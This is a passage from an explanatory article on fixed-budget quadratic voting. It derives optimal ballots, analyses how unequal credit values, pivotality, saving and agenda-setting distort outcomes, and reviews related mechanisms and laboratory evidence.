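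These credits can't be the unit for values, because a credit's worth depends on the other questions on the ballot. Values here are instead in points of well-being, on a scale that is the same for everyone.

### The best ballot

Call the budget *B*, the voter's values on the questions *u*₁, *u*₂ and so on, and the votes *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on. If one more vote raises the chance of winning by the same *p* on every question, the voter wants to make

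*pu*₁*v*₁ + *pu*₂*v*₂ + …

as large as possible while keeping

*v*₁² + *v*₂² + … ≤ *B*

A voter who buys votes with money subtracts their price from the gain. With a fixed budget of credits, the charge only limits how many votes the voter can cast.

When a voter has *v*₁ votes on the first question, the marginal cost of a vote there is 2*v*₁ credits, so one more credit buys 1/(2*v*₁) of a vote, which is worth *pu*₁/(2*v*₁) points. On the second question, one more credit is worth *pu*₂/(2*v*₂) points. If the first amount is larger, the voter gains by moving credits from the second question to the first, which raises *v*₁ and lowers *v*₂, until the two amounts are equal.

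At the best ballot, then, one more credit is worth the same on every question. This common amount is the credit value, written λ (lambda). Mathematicians call it a Lagrange multiplier, and economists call it the shadow price of the budget. Setting *pu*/(2*v*) equal to λ gives, for every question,

*v* = *pu*/(2λ)

To find λ, put these votes into the budget, which the voter spends in full:

(*p*²/4λ²)(*u*₁² + *u*₂² + …) = *B*, so λ = *pL*/(2√*B*), where *L* = √(*u*₁² + *u*₂² + …)

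*L* is the length of the voter's values when we draw them as an arrow. Values of 8 and 6 make an arrow that runs 8 units across and 6 up, and by Pythagoras's theorem its length is 10. Substituting λ into the formula for votes gives

*v* = √*B* × *u*/*L*

The ballot is therefore an arrow that points in the same direction as the voter's values but always has length √*B*. With 100 credits, the length is 10.

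A voter with values of 8 and 6 casts 8 votes on the first question and 6 on the second, for 64 and 36 credits. The table compares this ballot with three others, assuming a pivotality of one percentage point.

| Votes on question 1 | Votes on question 2 | Credits spent | Expected gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 100 + 0 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 6 | 64 + 36 | 1.00 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 50 + 50 | 0.99 |
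| 0 | 10 | 0 + 100 | 0.60 |

The credit value is 0.01 × 10/20, or 0.005 points. One extra credit would raise the expected gain from 1.00 to about 1.005.

The final formula for votes doesn't include pivotality, so voters with a fixed budget don't have to estimate their chance of swinging a result, as long as they believe it is the same on every question. This removes a weakness of the money version, in which Goodman and Porter's taxpayers bought twice as many votes per dollar at stake as the beneficiaries because they thought a vote was twice as likely to be decisive. With a fixed budget, a voter who doubles every estimate of *p* casts the same ballot. A campaign could still attract credits by persuading its supporters that one question was unusually close.

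### What a credit is worth to different people

The money version also has a λ, but it depends on things outside the vote, and the simple argument assumes it is the same for everyone. Lalley and Weyl make it the same by letting people save credits for later votes. With a fixed budget, λ is proportional to *L*, so each voter has their own λ.

A second voter, with values of 80 and 60, has ten times as much at stake on both questions as the voter with values of 8 and 6. A credit is also worth ten times as much to the second voter, 0.05 points instead of 0.005. These factors of ten cancel in the formula *v* = *pu*/(2λ), so both voters cast 8 votes on the first question and 6 on the second. If credits were instead worth 0.005 points to both voters outside the vote, the second would buy 80 votes and 60 votes for 10,000 credits.

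The vote total on a question is √*B* times the sum of everyone's *u*/*L*. Each person's values therefore count in inverse proportion to their *L*, which can change the result. Suppose Kira, Leo and Mona each have 100 credits to spend across two questions.

| Voter | Value, question 1 | Value, question 2 | Length *L* | Credit value in points | Votes, question 1 | Votes, question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
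| Kira | +30 | +40 | 50 | 0.025 | +6 | +8 |
| Leo | −4 | +3 | 5 | 0.0025 | −8 | +6 |
| Mona | −4 | +3 | 5 | 0.0025 | −8 | +6 |
| Total | +22 | +46 | | | −10 | +20 |

The first proposal fails, although passing it would have meant a net gain of 22 points. Kira has more than seven times as much at stake on it as Leo but casts fewer votes, because she needs most of her credits for the second question. If a credit were worth 0.0025 points to everyone, Kira would buy 60 votes on the first question, and the proposal would pass by 60 votes to 16.

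Nothing limits the size of such a loss. If Kira's values were +300 and +400, she would still cast 6 and 8 votes, and the group would forgo 292 points.

A voter can also have a large *L* without feeling strongly about any one question. Nora cares only about a proposed park, which would give her 20 points. Nine neighbors oppose the park, and each has 20 points at stake on it and on each of 99 other questions. Nora's *L* is 20, and she casts ten votes for the park. Each neighbor's *L* is 200, so each casts one vote on every question. The park wins by ten votes to nine, even though its opponents have 180 points at stake and Nora has 20. In return, the neighbors influence the other 99 questions, on which Nora spends nothing.

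### One question, or the same priorities

If the ballot has only one question, *L* is the size of the voter's single value, and *u*/*L* is either +1 or −1. Everyone casts ten votes, however much they stand to gain or lose, and the side with more people wins. In the earlier example, where Anne, Bruce and Carla each represented ten people, a fixed budget would have the ten supporters cast 100 votes for the project and the twenty opponents cast 200 against it. The project would fail, as it did under the majority rule that quadratic voting was supposed to improve on.

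Adding questions doesn't help if everyone has the same priorities. Suppose each voter has twice as much at stake on the first question as on the second, whichever sides they take. Everyone then casts 8.94 votes on the first and 4.47 on the second, and the majority wins both. Fixed credits can improve on majority voting only to the extent that people disagree about which questions matter most.

When they do disagree, the improvement can be large. Suppose three towns of equal size vote together on three landfills, one in each town. Each landfill takes 5 points from its host town and gives each of the others 1 point. If each town has one vote per question, every landfill passes by two votes to one, and every town ends up 3 points worse off than with no landfills. If each town instead has 100 credits, it casts 9.62 votes against its own landfill and 1.92 votes for each of the other two. Every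 landfill then fails by 9.62 votes to 3.85.

This result reflects a general property of the fixed budget. Each question goes to the side with the larger total after we divide every voter's value by that voter's *L*. Since a voter's *L* is the same for all questions, the combined results maximize a single weighted sum of everyone's well-being. Any change that made somebody better off and nobody worse off would increase this sum, so no such change is possible, and economists call the outcome Pareto optimal.

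The guarantee covers only exchanges among the questions on the ballot. A credit is worth ten times as many points to Kira as to Leo, so she might pay him for some of his credits, and both could gain. Tideman and Plassmann make this point about Hylland and Zeckhauser's earlier points scheme. If people also care about private goods and can't trade points for them, the result is Pareto optimal only by chance.

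### Ratios within a ballot

With a fixed budget, the votes on each person's ballot are still proportional to that person's values. Kira's values are in the ratio 3 to 4, and so are her votes. As in the money version, this holds only if she thinks a vote is equally likely to decide either question.

Only a quadratic price guarantees that votes are proportional to values. Under any smooth pricing rule, a voter who divides the budget well casts votes until the marginal costs on two questions are in the same ratio as the values. The votes are also in that ratio, whatever the values and the budget, only if the marginal cost is proportional to the number of votes, which makes the total price quadratic. The next table shows the ballots of a voter with four times as much at stake on the first question as on the second.

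| Total price of *v* votes | Votes, question 1 | Votes, question 2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| *v* | 100 | 0 | all on question 1 |
| *v* to the power 1.5 | 21.3 | 1.33 | 16 to 1 |
| *v*² | 9.70 | 2.43 | 4 to 1 |
| *v*³ | 4.46 | 2.23 | 2 to 1 |

At a flat price of one credit per vote, each credit has the same effect on any question, so a voter does best to spend them all on the question they value most, even if they value it at 8 and the next at 7.9. Dennis Mueller explained this weakness of ordinary point voting in the 1970s, and Tideman and Plassmann report that such schemes "almost always" give voters a reason to spend everything on a single issue.

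### Whole votes

Many systems sell only whole votes, so voters can't always keep their votes in proportion to how much they care about each question. Someone with 100 credits who cares equally about three questions would cast 5.77 votes on each if fractions were allowed. Five votes on each cost 75 credits, but six on each would cost 108. The most this voter can buy is 17 votes in total, either as 6, 6 and 5 for 97 credits or as 7, 5 and 5 for 99.

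These two ballots are worth the same to the voter. Someone reading the second would conclude that one question mattered 40 percent more to the voter than either of the others, although the voter cares equally about all three. A larger budget reduces this distortion. With 10,000 credits, the most uneven of the equally good ballots has 60 votes on one question and 54 on another, a difference of 11 percent.

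Long ballots have the opposite problem, because the ideal number of votes per question can fall below one. In the Colorado caucus, where members had 100 tokens for 107 bills, a member who cared equally about every bill would have wanted 0.97 votes on each. If tokens bought only whole votes, that member would have had to cast one vote on each of 100 bills and skip seven at random.

### Hylland and Zeckhauser's points

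Hylland and Zeckhauser applied the same constrained choice to quantities of public goods, such as acres of park and miles of road. As Tideman and Plassmann describe the scheme, the government first proposes an amount of each good. Citizens then request increases or decreases, and the squares of a citizen's requests may not add up to more than that citizen's points. The government adds the requests to its proposal and asks again, because the changes people want depend on the new quantities. The process is in equilibrium when the requests cancel out for every good.

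The mathematics is the same as for votes, except that pivotality does not appear, because a request changes the quantity for certain rather than the chance of winning. Each request equals the benefit of one more unit divided by twice the citizen's own Lagrange multiplier. If Kira's, Leo's and Mona's values were the benefits of one more acre and one more mile, their first requests would add up to 10 fewer acres and 20 more miles.

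The scheme follows the majority on a single yes-or-no question, and it settles on the median when people choose the amount of a single public good. Suppose five neighbors want a park of 1, 2, 3, 8 and 11 acres, and each person's loss is the square of the distance from the size they want. The total loss is smallest at 5 acres, the average. But at 5 acres, three neighbors spend all their points on a smaller park and two spend all theirs on a larger one. If the points buy small enough changes, the park shrinks to 3 acres, where two people want less and two want more. The total loss there is 94, compared with 74 at 5 acres. The neighbor in the middle has no further use for points, a complication that Hylland and Zeckhauser leave aside.

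Economists judge the quantity of a public good by a condition that Paul Samuelson set out in 1954. At the best quantity, everyone's benefits from one more unit add up to its cost. Tideman and Plassmann explain that the points scheme satisfies this condition when benefits and costs are measured in points. It generally satisfies the condition in dollars only if a point is worth the same number of dollars to every citizen, and they think it implausible that a government would know enough to arrange this. They still consider equal points "undoubtedly attractive" when all goods are public and come from existing resources, because differences in wealth then do not affect the result.

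### Adding directions instead of intensities

In the points scheme, equal length results from the budget, but other economists have chosen it deliberately. *Aggregating Local Preferences to Guide Marginal Policy Adjustments* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2013) proposes a rule, now known as normalized gradient addition, for turning survey answers into small changes in policy. A person's *gradient* lists how much a small change in each policy would add to their well-being, and it points towards the fastest improvement. The method scales every gradient to the same length, adds them up and moves policy a short way in the resulting direction.

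Kira's values of 30 and 40 scale down to 0.6 and 0.8, a vector of length 1. Multiplying by ten gives 6 and 8, her ballot under the fixed budget. Fixed-budget quadratic voting therefore does the same scaling, but voters do it themselves by spending their credits well. On yes-or-no questions, votes change each proposal's chance of passing rather than a quantity. The two methods match as long as a vote changes that chance by the same amount on every question.

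Benjamin and colleagues call their rule ordinal because it uses only the orientation of people's indifference surfaces. An indifference surface is a set of policies a person considers equally good, and its orientation shows which trades the person would accept. If Kira's values are again 30 for an acre of park and 40 for a mile of road, she would be no better or worse off after giving up four acres for three miles, since 4 × 30 equals 3 × 40. Someone with values of 3 and 4 would accept the same trade. No choice between combinations of park and road could show that Kira has ten times as much at stake, so a rule that relies only on such choices has no basis for giving her more influence.

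The rule also leaves people with almost nothing to gain by lying. When policy moves only a short distance, a person's well-being changes almost in a straight line, and reporting the true direction is then the best strategy. The gain from misreporting is "second order", so if policy moves a tenth as far, the possible gain falls to roughly a hundredth.

### A formal definition

*Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* formally defines a version with credits. It attributes the fixed-budget idea to Eric Posner and Nicholas Stephanopoulos, who proposed in 2017 that voters divide tokens among several referenda. The definition, however, covers a single election in which only one of several possible outcomes can win. Each voter casts a whole number of votes for or against each outcome, and the squares of those numbers can total at most *B*. The outcome with the highest total wins, and a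 random draw settles ties. A voter's utility is the average value of the result and includes no payment or refund.

The formula for separate questions doesn't apply to this kind of election, because votes on different outcomes are not equally likely to affect the result. Suppose there are three candidates and everyone knows that only the first two can win. A voter then cares only about the gap between those two. With fractional votes, the best ballot has 7.07 votes for the preferred front-runner, 7.07 against the other and none on the third candidate, however strongly the voter feels. So the front-runner whom more voters prefer wins. A voter whose favorite is the third candidate gives a front-runner more votes than that favorite. The paper proves that the method does not prevent this form of strategic voting.

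The paper also concludes that quadratic voting is safe from the tyranny of the majority, with or without a fixed budget, in the sense that an outcome can lose even if at least half of the voters rank it first. The proof is an example with two outcomes, in which two voters cast one vote each for the first and a third voter casts three votes for the second, which wins.

With nine credits each, these ballots are possible, but the first two voters have no reason to cast them. Each could cast two votes for the first outcome and two against the second, for eight credits. The third voter can't create a larger gap than either of them, so the majority wins. In any contest between two outcomes, voters who use their budgets in their own interest all have an effect of the same size, so the larger side wins. The proof shows that a majority can lose if its members hold back credits, but a fixed budget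 gives them no reason to do so.

Eguia and colleagues prove that when people vote with real transfers of wealth, the payments shrink toward zero as the group grows. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* bases a second argument on this result, inferring that even a small budget will be large enough once the group is big enough, and that results for the money version will therefore carry over. The inference would hold for a cap on how much money people can spend, since a cap that nobody wants to reach has no effect, but it fails for credits that have no other use. Payments shrink in the money version because a vote becomes less likely to matter while a dollar keeps its value. When leftover credits are worthless, voters spend the full budget however small the chance that their votes matter, so an election with one yes-or-no question follows the majority whatever the size of the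 group.

### Is equal length fair?

The case for counting everyone's credits equally also supports giving everyone ballots of equal length. If nobody can compare how strongly Kira and Leo feel, giving them ballots of the same length treats them equally.

*Quadratic voting and types of one person, one vote* (2020), a post on the blog Technically Exists, helps make this idea of equality more precise by distinguishing three levels of "one person, one vote". The first requires each voter to have exactly one ballot. The second also requires all ballots to have the same weight, and the third requires that for every possible ballot there is another that exactly cancels it. A fixed budget meets the first requirement. It also meets the third, because anyone can cancel Kira's 6 and 8 votes by casting −6 and −8, which cost the same.

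Whether it meets the second requirement depends on what counts as weight. Every complete ballot uses 100 credits, but Nora casts ten votes in total while each of her neighbors casts a hundred. Equal numbers of votes would require a flat price, which would lead people to put everything on one question. So equal length is one reasonable way to equalize influence over a whole ballot, but not the only one.

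Part of the problem would remain even if we could compare people's feelings. In Nora's case, everyone has the same 20 points at stake on the park, and knowing this for certain would not change the result. A defender of the result has to argue that people are entitled to equal shares of influence over the whole agenda, and that Nora chose to use hers on the park. People who accept this principle about power may also accept the loss of 160 points. But the principle gives no reason to expect the outcome with the larger sum of values, except when everyone's *L* happens to be the same.

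The principle is most convincing for a long and varied agenda, where most people have something important at stake. It is weak when a ballot covers a few questions that could ruin some voters and barely affect others. If all of Kira's major interests are on the same short ballot, she can't make up for losing the first question by winning somewhere else.

Equal length also gives power to whoever chooses the questions. Suppose the organizers add a third question on which Leo and Mona each have 20 points at stake and Kira has none. Leo and Mona now spend most of their credits on it, so each casts 1.94 votes against the first proposal instead of 8. Kira still casts 6 votes for the first proposal, and it passes, although nobody has changed their mind about it. The new result happens to be the utilitarian choice, but the organizers could reverse it by adding a fourth question on which only Kira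 had a stake, worth 70 points to her. She would then cast 3.49 votes for the first proposal against a combined 3.88, and it would fail again. In the money version, under the premises of the simple argument, an extra question would not affect the votes on the existing ones. With a fixed budget, equal treatment therefore requires a fair way of setting the agenda as well as equal credits.

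## When credits work like money: saving, many issues and unequal odds

Many of the fixed budget's problems arise because leftover credits are worthless. Lalley and Weyl avoid these problems by assuming that people can save credits for a long series of minor decisions, so that a saved credit keeps a constant value. Whether the argument for the square then carries over depends on λ, the value of one more credit to a given voter.

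### What a saved credit has to be worth

When voters can save credits, the best number of votes is still *v* = *pu*/(2λ), where *u* is in points and λ is now the value of a credit in later votes. For credits to work like money, λ must stay the same as a voter spends. It must also be the same for every voter, because the vote total adds up everyone's *u*/λ.

A voter's λ stays nearly constant if no single question takes up much of the budget. The value of a credit is inversely proportional to the square root of the credits left for later questions. Someone with 100 credits and 100 equally important questions spends one credit on the first, which raises the value of a credit by half a percent. With only two equally important questions, the same person spends 50 credits on the first, which raises it by 41 percent.

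A long agenda does not keep the value of a credit steady if one question matters much more to a voter than the rest. Suppose she has 10 points at stake on each of 99 questions and 100 points on one more. She casts 7.1 votes on the important question, but would have cast 10 if a credit had kept the value it would have with 10 points at stake on every question. Cai, Li and Wu (2026), in *Artificial Currency and Separate Selling*, describe the same limitation in systems that use play money to hand out private goods, such as places in popular courses. A participant can direct spending toward what she values most, but "her budget does not grow when her values are unusually high".

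### Many issues

A long agenda is not enough to make credits equally valuable to all voters, because a credit's value, λ, is proportional to *L*, the length of the voter's vector of values. But suppose each voter's value *u* on each of *K* questions is an independent draw from the same distribution. Then *L*² is the sum of *K* draws of *u*², and by the law of large numbers, *L*²/*K* approaches the average of *u*² for every voter as *K* grows. The relative differences between voters' *L*s therefore shrink.

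The next table shows how quickly this happens if values follow a bell curve centered on zero. It assumes a large group and the same pivotality on every question. The expected inefficiency then depends only on how much *L* varies:

1/2 − (average of *L*)/(2√(average of *L*²))

| Questions | Standard deviation of *L*, as a share of its average | Expected inefficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 10% |
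| 2 | 52% | 5.7% |
| 10 | 23% | 1.2% |
| 100 | 7% | 0.12% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 0.01% |

The top row is majority voting, since everyone casts the same number of votes when there is only one question. Ten questions remove most of the inefficiency, and a hundred remove almost all of it. However, the calculation assumes price-taking. Posner and Weyl noted in 2017 that nobody knew whether Lalley and Weyl's theorems about strategic voters carry over to a series of referendums with an artificial currency.

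The differences shrink much more slowly if people occasionally have an enormous amount at stake. Suppose each question has a one-in-a-thousand chance of mattering 1,000 points to a voter, and otherwise matters 1 point. On a ballot of 100 questions, about one voter in ten has a question worth 1,000 points. That voter spends nearly everything on it and casts ten votes, while a voter whose questions are all worth 1 point casts one vote on each. Eleven opponents with 1 point each at stake can therefore outvote a person with 1,000. Bringing the standard deviation of *L* down to 3 percent of its average would take roughly 280,000 questions.

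For private goods, Cai and colleagues handle rare high values with a second device, separate auctions in which people bid by wasting something real, such as time in a queue. They prove that the better of the two devices always provides at least 1/3.8 of the best achievable benefit, after subtracting the waste, while either one alone can provide almost none of it. In their proof, each participant has a personal budget based on what the organizers know about that person's likely values.

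### People who care more about everything

If some people care more about every question, a credit stays worth more to them than to other people, however many questions there are. Suppose 40 residents of a town typically have 3 points at stake on each council decision, and 60 residents typically have 1. The first group's *L* is about three times the second's, so everyone casts about the same number of votes. If the 40 oppose a proposal and the 60 support it, the proposal passes by 60 to 40, although its opponents have 120 points at stake and its supporters have 60.

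In a large electorate where half the voters care three times as much as the rest, and values otherwise follow a bell curve, the expected inefficiency of quadratic voting with a fixed budget levels off at about 5 percent as questions are added, compared with 14 percent for majority voting. The fixed budget still helps because voters can show which questions matter most to them, but organizers still can't learn from the extra questions who cares more overall.

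By Lalley and Weyl's standard, which measures value in credits, passing the proposal is right because three points are worth as many credits to someone in the first group as one point is to someone in the second. That standard assumes a fair distribution, and a long agenda is not independent evidence for that assumption.

Organizers who wanted to count points could give the first group more credits. *From Monetary to Nonmonetary Mechanism Design via Artificial Currencies* (Gorokh, Banerjee and Iyer 2021) shows in general how to turn a one-off decision rule that uses money into a repeated one that uses artificial currency, with losses that vanish over time. This approach bases each participant's starting budget on the total they would be expected to pay, as *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (2025) explains. Under a quadratic price, people with three times as much at stake pay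 nine times as much, so they would need 900 credits for every 100 the others receive. They would then cast three times as many votes, as in the money version. But the organizers would need to know in advance who belongs to which group, and everyone would have a reason to claim to be in the first.

Onyeze, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Allocation of Public Goods with Approximate Core Equilibria*, study people who repeatedly share a resource, such as researchers with access to a telescope, and pay for it with artificial credits. They don't try to equalize credit values. Each participant divides all their values by one constant, chosen so that their credits last until the end. This constant plays the part of λ and differs between people. Since the values are on different scales, Onyeze and colleagues consider their sum an unreasonable measure of success. They instead ask whether any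 group could use its own share of the resource to make all its members better off. Spending credits at an even pace is not always the best strategy in their model. If the others spend too fast and run out early, a participant may do better by spending fast too, because nobody will be left to share the later costs.

### Linking decisions

Jackson and Sonnenschein's *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (2005, published in *Econometrica* in 2007) proves a broader result about what many decisions can reveal. In its first example, two people choose between two options, and each person's value is equally likely to be −2, −1, 1 or 2. If they disagree, the option with the more intense supporter should win. With only one decision, nobody can find out who that is, because each person would claim an intensity of 2.

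Now suppose the two people face 100 such decisions. Each person must report each of the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 on exactly 25 of them, and the organizers treat the reports as true. Someone who reports a 2 where the true value is 1 has to report a 1 somewhere else, perhaps where the true value is 2. That person then wins more of the minor disputes but fewer of the major ones, and so does not benefit from misreporting.

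People's actual values rarely match the quotas exactly, so some reports have to be false. With 100 decisions, the smallest possible number of false reports averages about 7, and with 10,000 decisions it averages about 70. Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that the share of wrong decisions tends to zero as decisions multiply. (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, show that the strategies in the proof can involve more false reports than the minimum, which requires a looser definition of approximate truthfulness but leaves the main theorem standing.)

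This result does not need a large group or equal pivotality, and it holds for any target rule as long as no other rule would be better for everyone, judged in advance. But the organizers must know how often each person has each value, and values must be independent between people and between decisions. Fixed-budget quadratic voting requires much less knowledge, since everyone gets the same number of credits. If the organizers know nothing about how values on different questions are related, quotas may not help at all. *Prior-Free Delegation* (2026) proves this for a related problem, where one person leaves several decisions to someone better informed.

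Jackson and Sonnenschein's quotas don't compare people's well-being either. As they point out, linking two decisions lets the organizers ask each person which one matters more. If the target is the largest total in points, the organizers must already know that one person's typical value is 3 and another's is 1. From the reports, they then learn only which decisions are typical for each person.

### Unequal odds

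So far, a vote has been equally likely to swing every question. If voters expect some results to be closer than others, the best ballot follows *pu*, the value multiplied by the pivotality on that question. The number of votes on a question is

√*B* × *pu*/*M*

where *M* is the square root of the sum of (*pu*)² over all the questions.

Suppose a voter with 100 credits has 10 points at stake on each of two questions, and one more vote raises the chance of winning by 0.03 on the first and 0.04 on the second. The values of *pu* are 0.3 and 0.4, so *M* is 0.5, and the voter does best by casting 6 votes on the first question and 8 on the second. Someone who read this ballot as a list of priorities would conclude that the second question mattered a third more to the voter, although both matter equally.

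In the money version, unequal odds also affect how many votes people buy, but if all voters have the same pivotality on a question, it cancels out of the result. With a fixed budget, the pivotality on one question affects *M*, and therefore λ, by different amounts for different voters, which can change who wins on another question.

Omar and Priya each value a first proposal at +5 and a second at +12. Rosa values them at −12 and +5. All three have an *L* of 13, so their credit values are equal if the odds are the same on both proposals. Their values for the first proposal sum to −2, so it should fail. The table shows what happens as they revise how likely they think a vote is to swing the second proposal.

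| Pivotality on question 2, relative to question 1 | Omar's votes, question 1 | Priya's votes, question 1 | Rosa's votes, question 1 | Result on question 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice | 2.04 | 2.04 | −7.68 | fails by 3.60 |
| The same | 3.85 | 3.85 | −9.23 | fails by 1.54 |
| Half | 6.40 | 6.40 | −9.79 | passes by 3.01 |
| A tenth | 9.72 | 9.72 | −9.99 | passes by 9.46 |

Since all three support the second proposal, they may well realize that it is sure to pass. Omar and Priya then move most of their credits to the first question, where Rosa had already put most of hers. The first proposal now passes, even though nobody's values have changed. If a saved credit were worth the same fixed amount to all three, their votes on the first question would stay in the ratio 5 to 5 to −12, and the proposal would fail in every row.

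If only one question on a ballot is close, nearly everyone spends most of their credits on it, and the result follows the majority. A long ballot protects against this only if many of its questions are close. If a ballot has 100 questions and a vote is ten times as likely to swing one of them as any of the others, the value of a credit varies from person to person about as much as it would with four equally close questions.

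### Lopsided contests and refunds

A fixed budget gives lopsided contests one protection that money doesn't. With 100 credits, nobody can cast more than ten votes, however much they have at stake, so no one person can overturn a lead of more than ten votes. If 10,000 people split 60 to 40, they produce that lead by casting slightly more than 0.005 votes each. Saving weakens the protection, since someone who has saved 10,000 credits can cast a hundred votes.

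Unequal odds also discourage supporters of an unlikely proposal from spending credits on it. One suggested remedy is to refund the losing side's credits, which matters only if people can use them later. If a voter's side has a chance *q* of winning, *v* votes then use about *qv*² credits on average instead of *v*², and the voter buys *pu*/(2λ*q*) votes. People who expect to lose give up fewer credits on average for the same number of votes than people who expect to win, so they buy more votes per point at stake.

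Suppose supporters of a proposal have a total of 300 points at stake, opponents have 100, and a credit has the same value to everyone. If everyone gives the proposal a 90 percent chance of passing, supporters' votes are proportional to 300/0.9, or 333, and opponents' to 100/0.1, or 1,000. The opponents would then win easily, so the expectation would be wrong. The two sides balance at a 75 percent chance, where both totals are proportional to 400. In a large group, voters' expectations can therefore be correct only if the worse outcome, rejection, has about a one-in-four chance. Without the refund, the proposal would almost always pass.

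### Who sets the agenda

John Patty and Maggie Penn raised the concern that, in the money version, people might put an issue they don't care about on the ballot because a divisive vote raises more revenue to share out as refunds. Posner and Weyl expect this to matter little in large groups, where each refund is small, and note that artificial credits remove the motive completely.

Credits create a different motive for adding a question, since it can draw opponents' credits away from an old one. This tactic is less effective if opponents see little chance that their votes will swing the new question. Suppose an opponent has 4 points at stake on a proposal and spends their whole budget on ten votes against it. If the organizers add a question on which the opponent has 20 points at stake, and a vote is equally likely to swing either question, the opponent's votes against the original proposal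 fall to 1.96. If a vote is only a tenth as likely to swing the new question, they fall only to 8.94.

A long agenda limits the tactic further. If the same opponent has 4 points at stake on each of 100 equally close questions, adding the 20-point question reduces their votes on each of the others by 11 percent, compared with 80 percent when there was only one. Saved credits also limit the tactic if voters know which questions are coming. But organizers who control the timing can still hold an important vote just after their opponents have spent heavily on something else.

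### Whether budgets matter in large groups

Eguia and Xefteris write that their result on shrinking payments holds "even if agents face tight budget constraints", but the voters in their model pay in money. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* infers from a similar result that fixed budgets of credits work the same way in large groups, although the voters in its model have no other use for their credits.

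The next table compares the two versions on a single, evenly balanced question. The voter has 100 units at stake, and values across voters have a standard deviation of 100. The units are credits in the money version and points in the fixed-budget version, where each voter has 100 credits with no other use.

| Other voters | Votes, money version | Credits spent, money version | Votes, fixed budget | Credits spent, fixed budget | Value of one more fixed-budget credit, in points |
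|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 10 | 100 | 0.002 |
| 160,000 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 10 | 100 | 0.0005 |
| 2,560,000 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 10 | 100 | 0.0001 |

With a fixed budget, the value of a credit falls but the amount voters spend does not, because spending a credit worth even a ten-thousandth of a point is better than throwing it away.

Letting people save credits does not make the inference valid. If all the later votes take place in the same electorate, pivotality falls on every question as the group grows, and λ falls with it, so the ratio *p*/λ and the number of votes stay the same. Someone with 100 credits and 100 similar questions spends one credit on each, whether the electorate has ten thousand people or ten million. Saved credits work more like money when there are more questions.

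Posner and Weyl argue in their introduction that quadratic voting can work with tight budgets because people in a large population will spend little. This fits voting with money. But they also consider it plausible that most voters with artificial currency will use up their budgets, which fits credits that have no other use.

### Credits for a lifetime of elections

In *Quadratic Election Law*, Posner and Stephanopoulos (2016) consider quadratic voting an awkward fit with American legal and political traditions and look for modified versions that courts would accept. In the version they published in 2017, as Posner and Weyl describe it, voters would receive artificial currency, perhaps at age 18, and more periodically after that. They could spend it on candidates and referendums at any level of government. Posner and Stephanopoulos expect few constitutional problems, partly because courts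 have upheld cumulative voting, in which people can put several votes on one candidate, each at the same price.

This proposal comes closest to Lalley and Weyl's long series of decisions, but it combines contests in which a vote has very different odds of changing the result. Suppose a national electorate is 10,000 times as large as a town's, both contests are evenly balanced, and everyone has ten times as much at stake in the national one. If people divide 100 credits between the two, in equilibrium they cast about 9.5 votes in the town contest and 3 in the national one, spending 91 percent of their credits locally. In the few towns without a competitive local race, residents spend all 100 credits on ten national votes. They have more than three times the national influence of people elsewhere with the same stakes, only because their local race is less competitive.

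Posner and Stephanopoulos leave open how long credits would last and how often voters would receive more. If credits never expire, their value depends on how many elections a voter still expects to vote in. Someone with 100 credits who expects 50 equally important contests can cast 1.4 votes in each, while someone who expects only five, perhaps because of age or a planned move abroad, can cast 4.5. Regular additions reduce this difference, but people can still build up unequal holdings. A voter who receives 100 credits a year and saves them for ten years can cast 31.6 votes on one question, while someone who spends everything each year can cast ten.

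Technically Exists objects that credits that last between elections make some ballots available only to some people. A voter with ten credits can give one candidate three votes and another one vote, but a voter with nine credits can't. If their holdings differ only because of past choices, a defender could reply that both voters had the same opportunities. Making credits expire after each election would restore equal holdings but remove the reason to save, and each ballot would again have its own fixed budget.

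## What people do when they vote this way

Someone who casts five votes on one question and one on another has expressed a graded preference. Showing that the first question matters five times as much to that person is harder, because researchers must measure the voter's values separately from the votes. Showing that quadratic voting leads to better decisions requires different evidence, since a group can choose well even when its members' votes are not proportional to their values. Most studies of quadratic voting show only that people grade their votes. In the best test of proportionality, votes rose with value, but much more slowly than the theory predicts.

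### Votes bought with money

In a laboratory, experimenters can set how much the result of a vote is worth to each person, and so know exactly how many votes each should buy. Goeree and Zhang did this with 250 people at two universities in Zurich, who voted in groups of three or eleven. In each round, a computer gave every participant a preferred option and a stake of either 10 points, with a probability of three quarters, or 70 points. Participants gained their stake if their option won and lost it if it didn't, so winning was worth 20 or 140 points more than losing. They could buy up to ten whole votes with points, which the experimenters later exchanged for Swiss francs. Each participant was refunded the average of what the others paid. After 20 rounds of both quadratic and majority voting, each group chose one of the two methods for another 20 rounds.

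In the groups of eleven that paid *v*²/3 points for *v* votes, each extra vote changed the odds by almost the same amount, as the simple argument assumes. The best ballot was one vote for people with low stakes and seven for people with high stakes, or one and five votes at twice the price. The table compares these predictions with the average ballots in the second part of the experiment.

| Group size | Price of *v* votes | Best ballots (low, high stakes) | Average ballots (low, high stakes) | Ratio of the averages |
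|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2*v*²/3 | 1, 5 | 1.6, 4.4 | 2.7 |
| 11 | 2*v*²/3 | 1, 5 | 1.7, 5.2 | 3.0 |
| 11 | *v*²/3 | 1, 7 | 2.3, 5.8 | 2.5 |

People with seven times as much at stake bought only 2.5 to 3 times as many votes. Those with low stakes made the largest relative error, buying about twice as many votes as they should have. Halving the price in the groups of eleven should have left their ballots at one vote, but the average rose from 1.7 to 2.3. Goeree and Zhang conclude that participants thought mainly about what votes cost and less about their chance of changing the result.

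At the higher price, people with high and low stakes spent about the same share of their value on votes. If everyone had bought the number of votes that was best for them, the share would have been more than three times as large for people with high stakes. This fits Kaplow and Kominers's suggestion that people make their spending, rather than their votes, proportional to how much they care. The ratio of high-stakes to low-stakes votes would then be the square root of seven, or 2.65, which is within the range that Goeree and Zhang observed.

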